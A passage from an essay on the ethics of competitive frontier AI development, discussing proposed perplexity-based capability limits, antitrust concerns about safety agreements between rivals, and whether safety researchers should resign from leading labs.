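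Even then, the excuse does not remove all of the doctor's duties. He should report the governor if anyone will listen, and he owes something to a prisoner he harms. Nussbaum distinguishes the obvious question of which option is best from the tragic question of whether any option is free of serious wrongdoing. Carrying on might be a developer's best option and still wrong people who never agreed to the risk. Hansson would add that a rival's willingness to expose those people is not their permission.

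### Agreeing on limits

Companies that agree on precautions can choose an option that none of them had alone. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman tried to create such an option by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Following an idea of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

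Kaplan's objection matters because each company must be able to tell whether the other is keeping the agreement. If a rival can technically stay under the limit while its models become more dangerous, the agreement might not raise q.

Competition law may also be an obstacle. Courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption.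 Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The subscribers have a point, since companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out. A limit set by law would largely avoid this problem, and would also bind a company that refused to join. But a law would take longer to put in place, and a national law would not reach developers abroad.

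Employees face a smaller version of the same choice. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A safety researcher might answer that someone less careful would take the job. That could be true of a single resignation, but a company would struggle to replace a hundred specialists at once. Leaving can also affect what others do. Trent recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about extinction, days before Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The timing does not prove that the resignation prompted Amodei's essay, but a researcher who considers only how careful a replacement would be overlooks that possibility.
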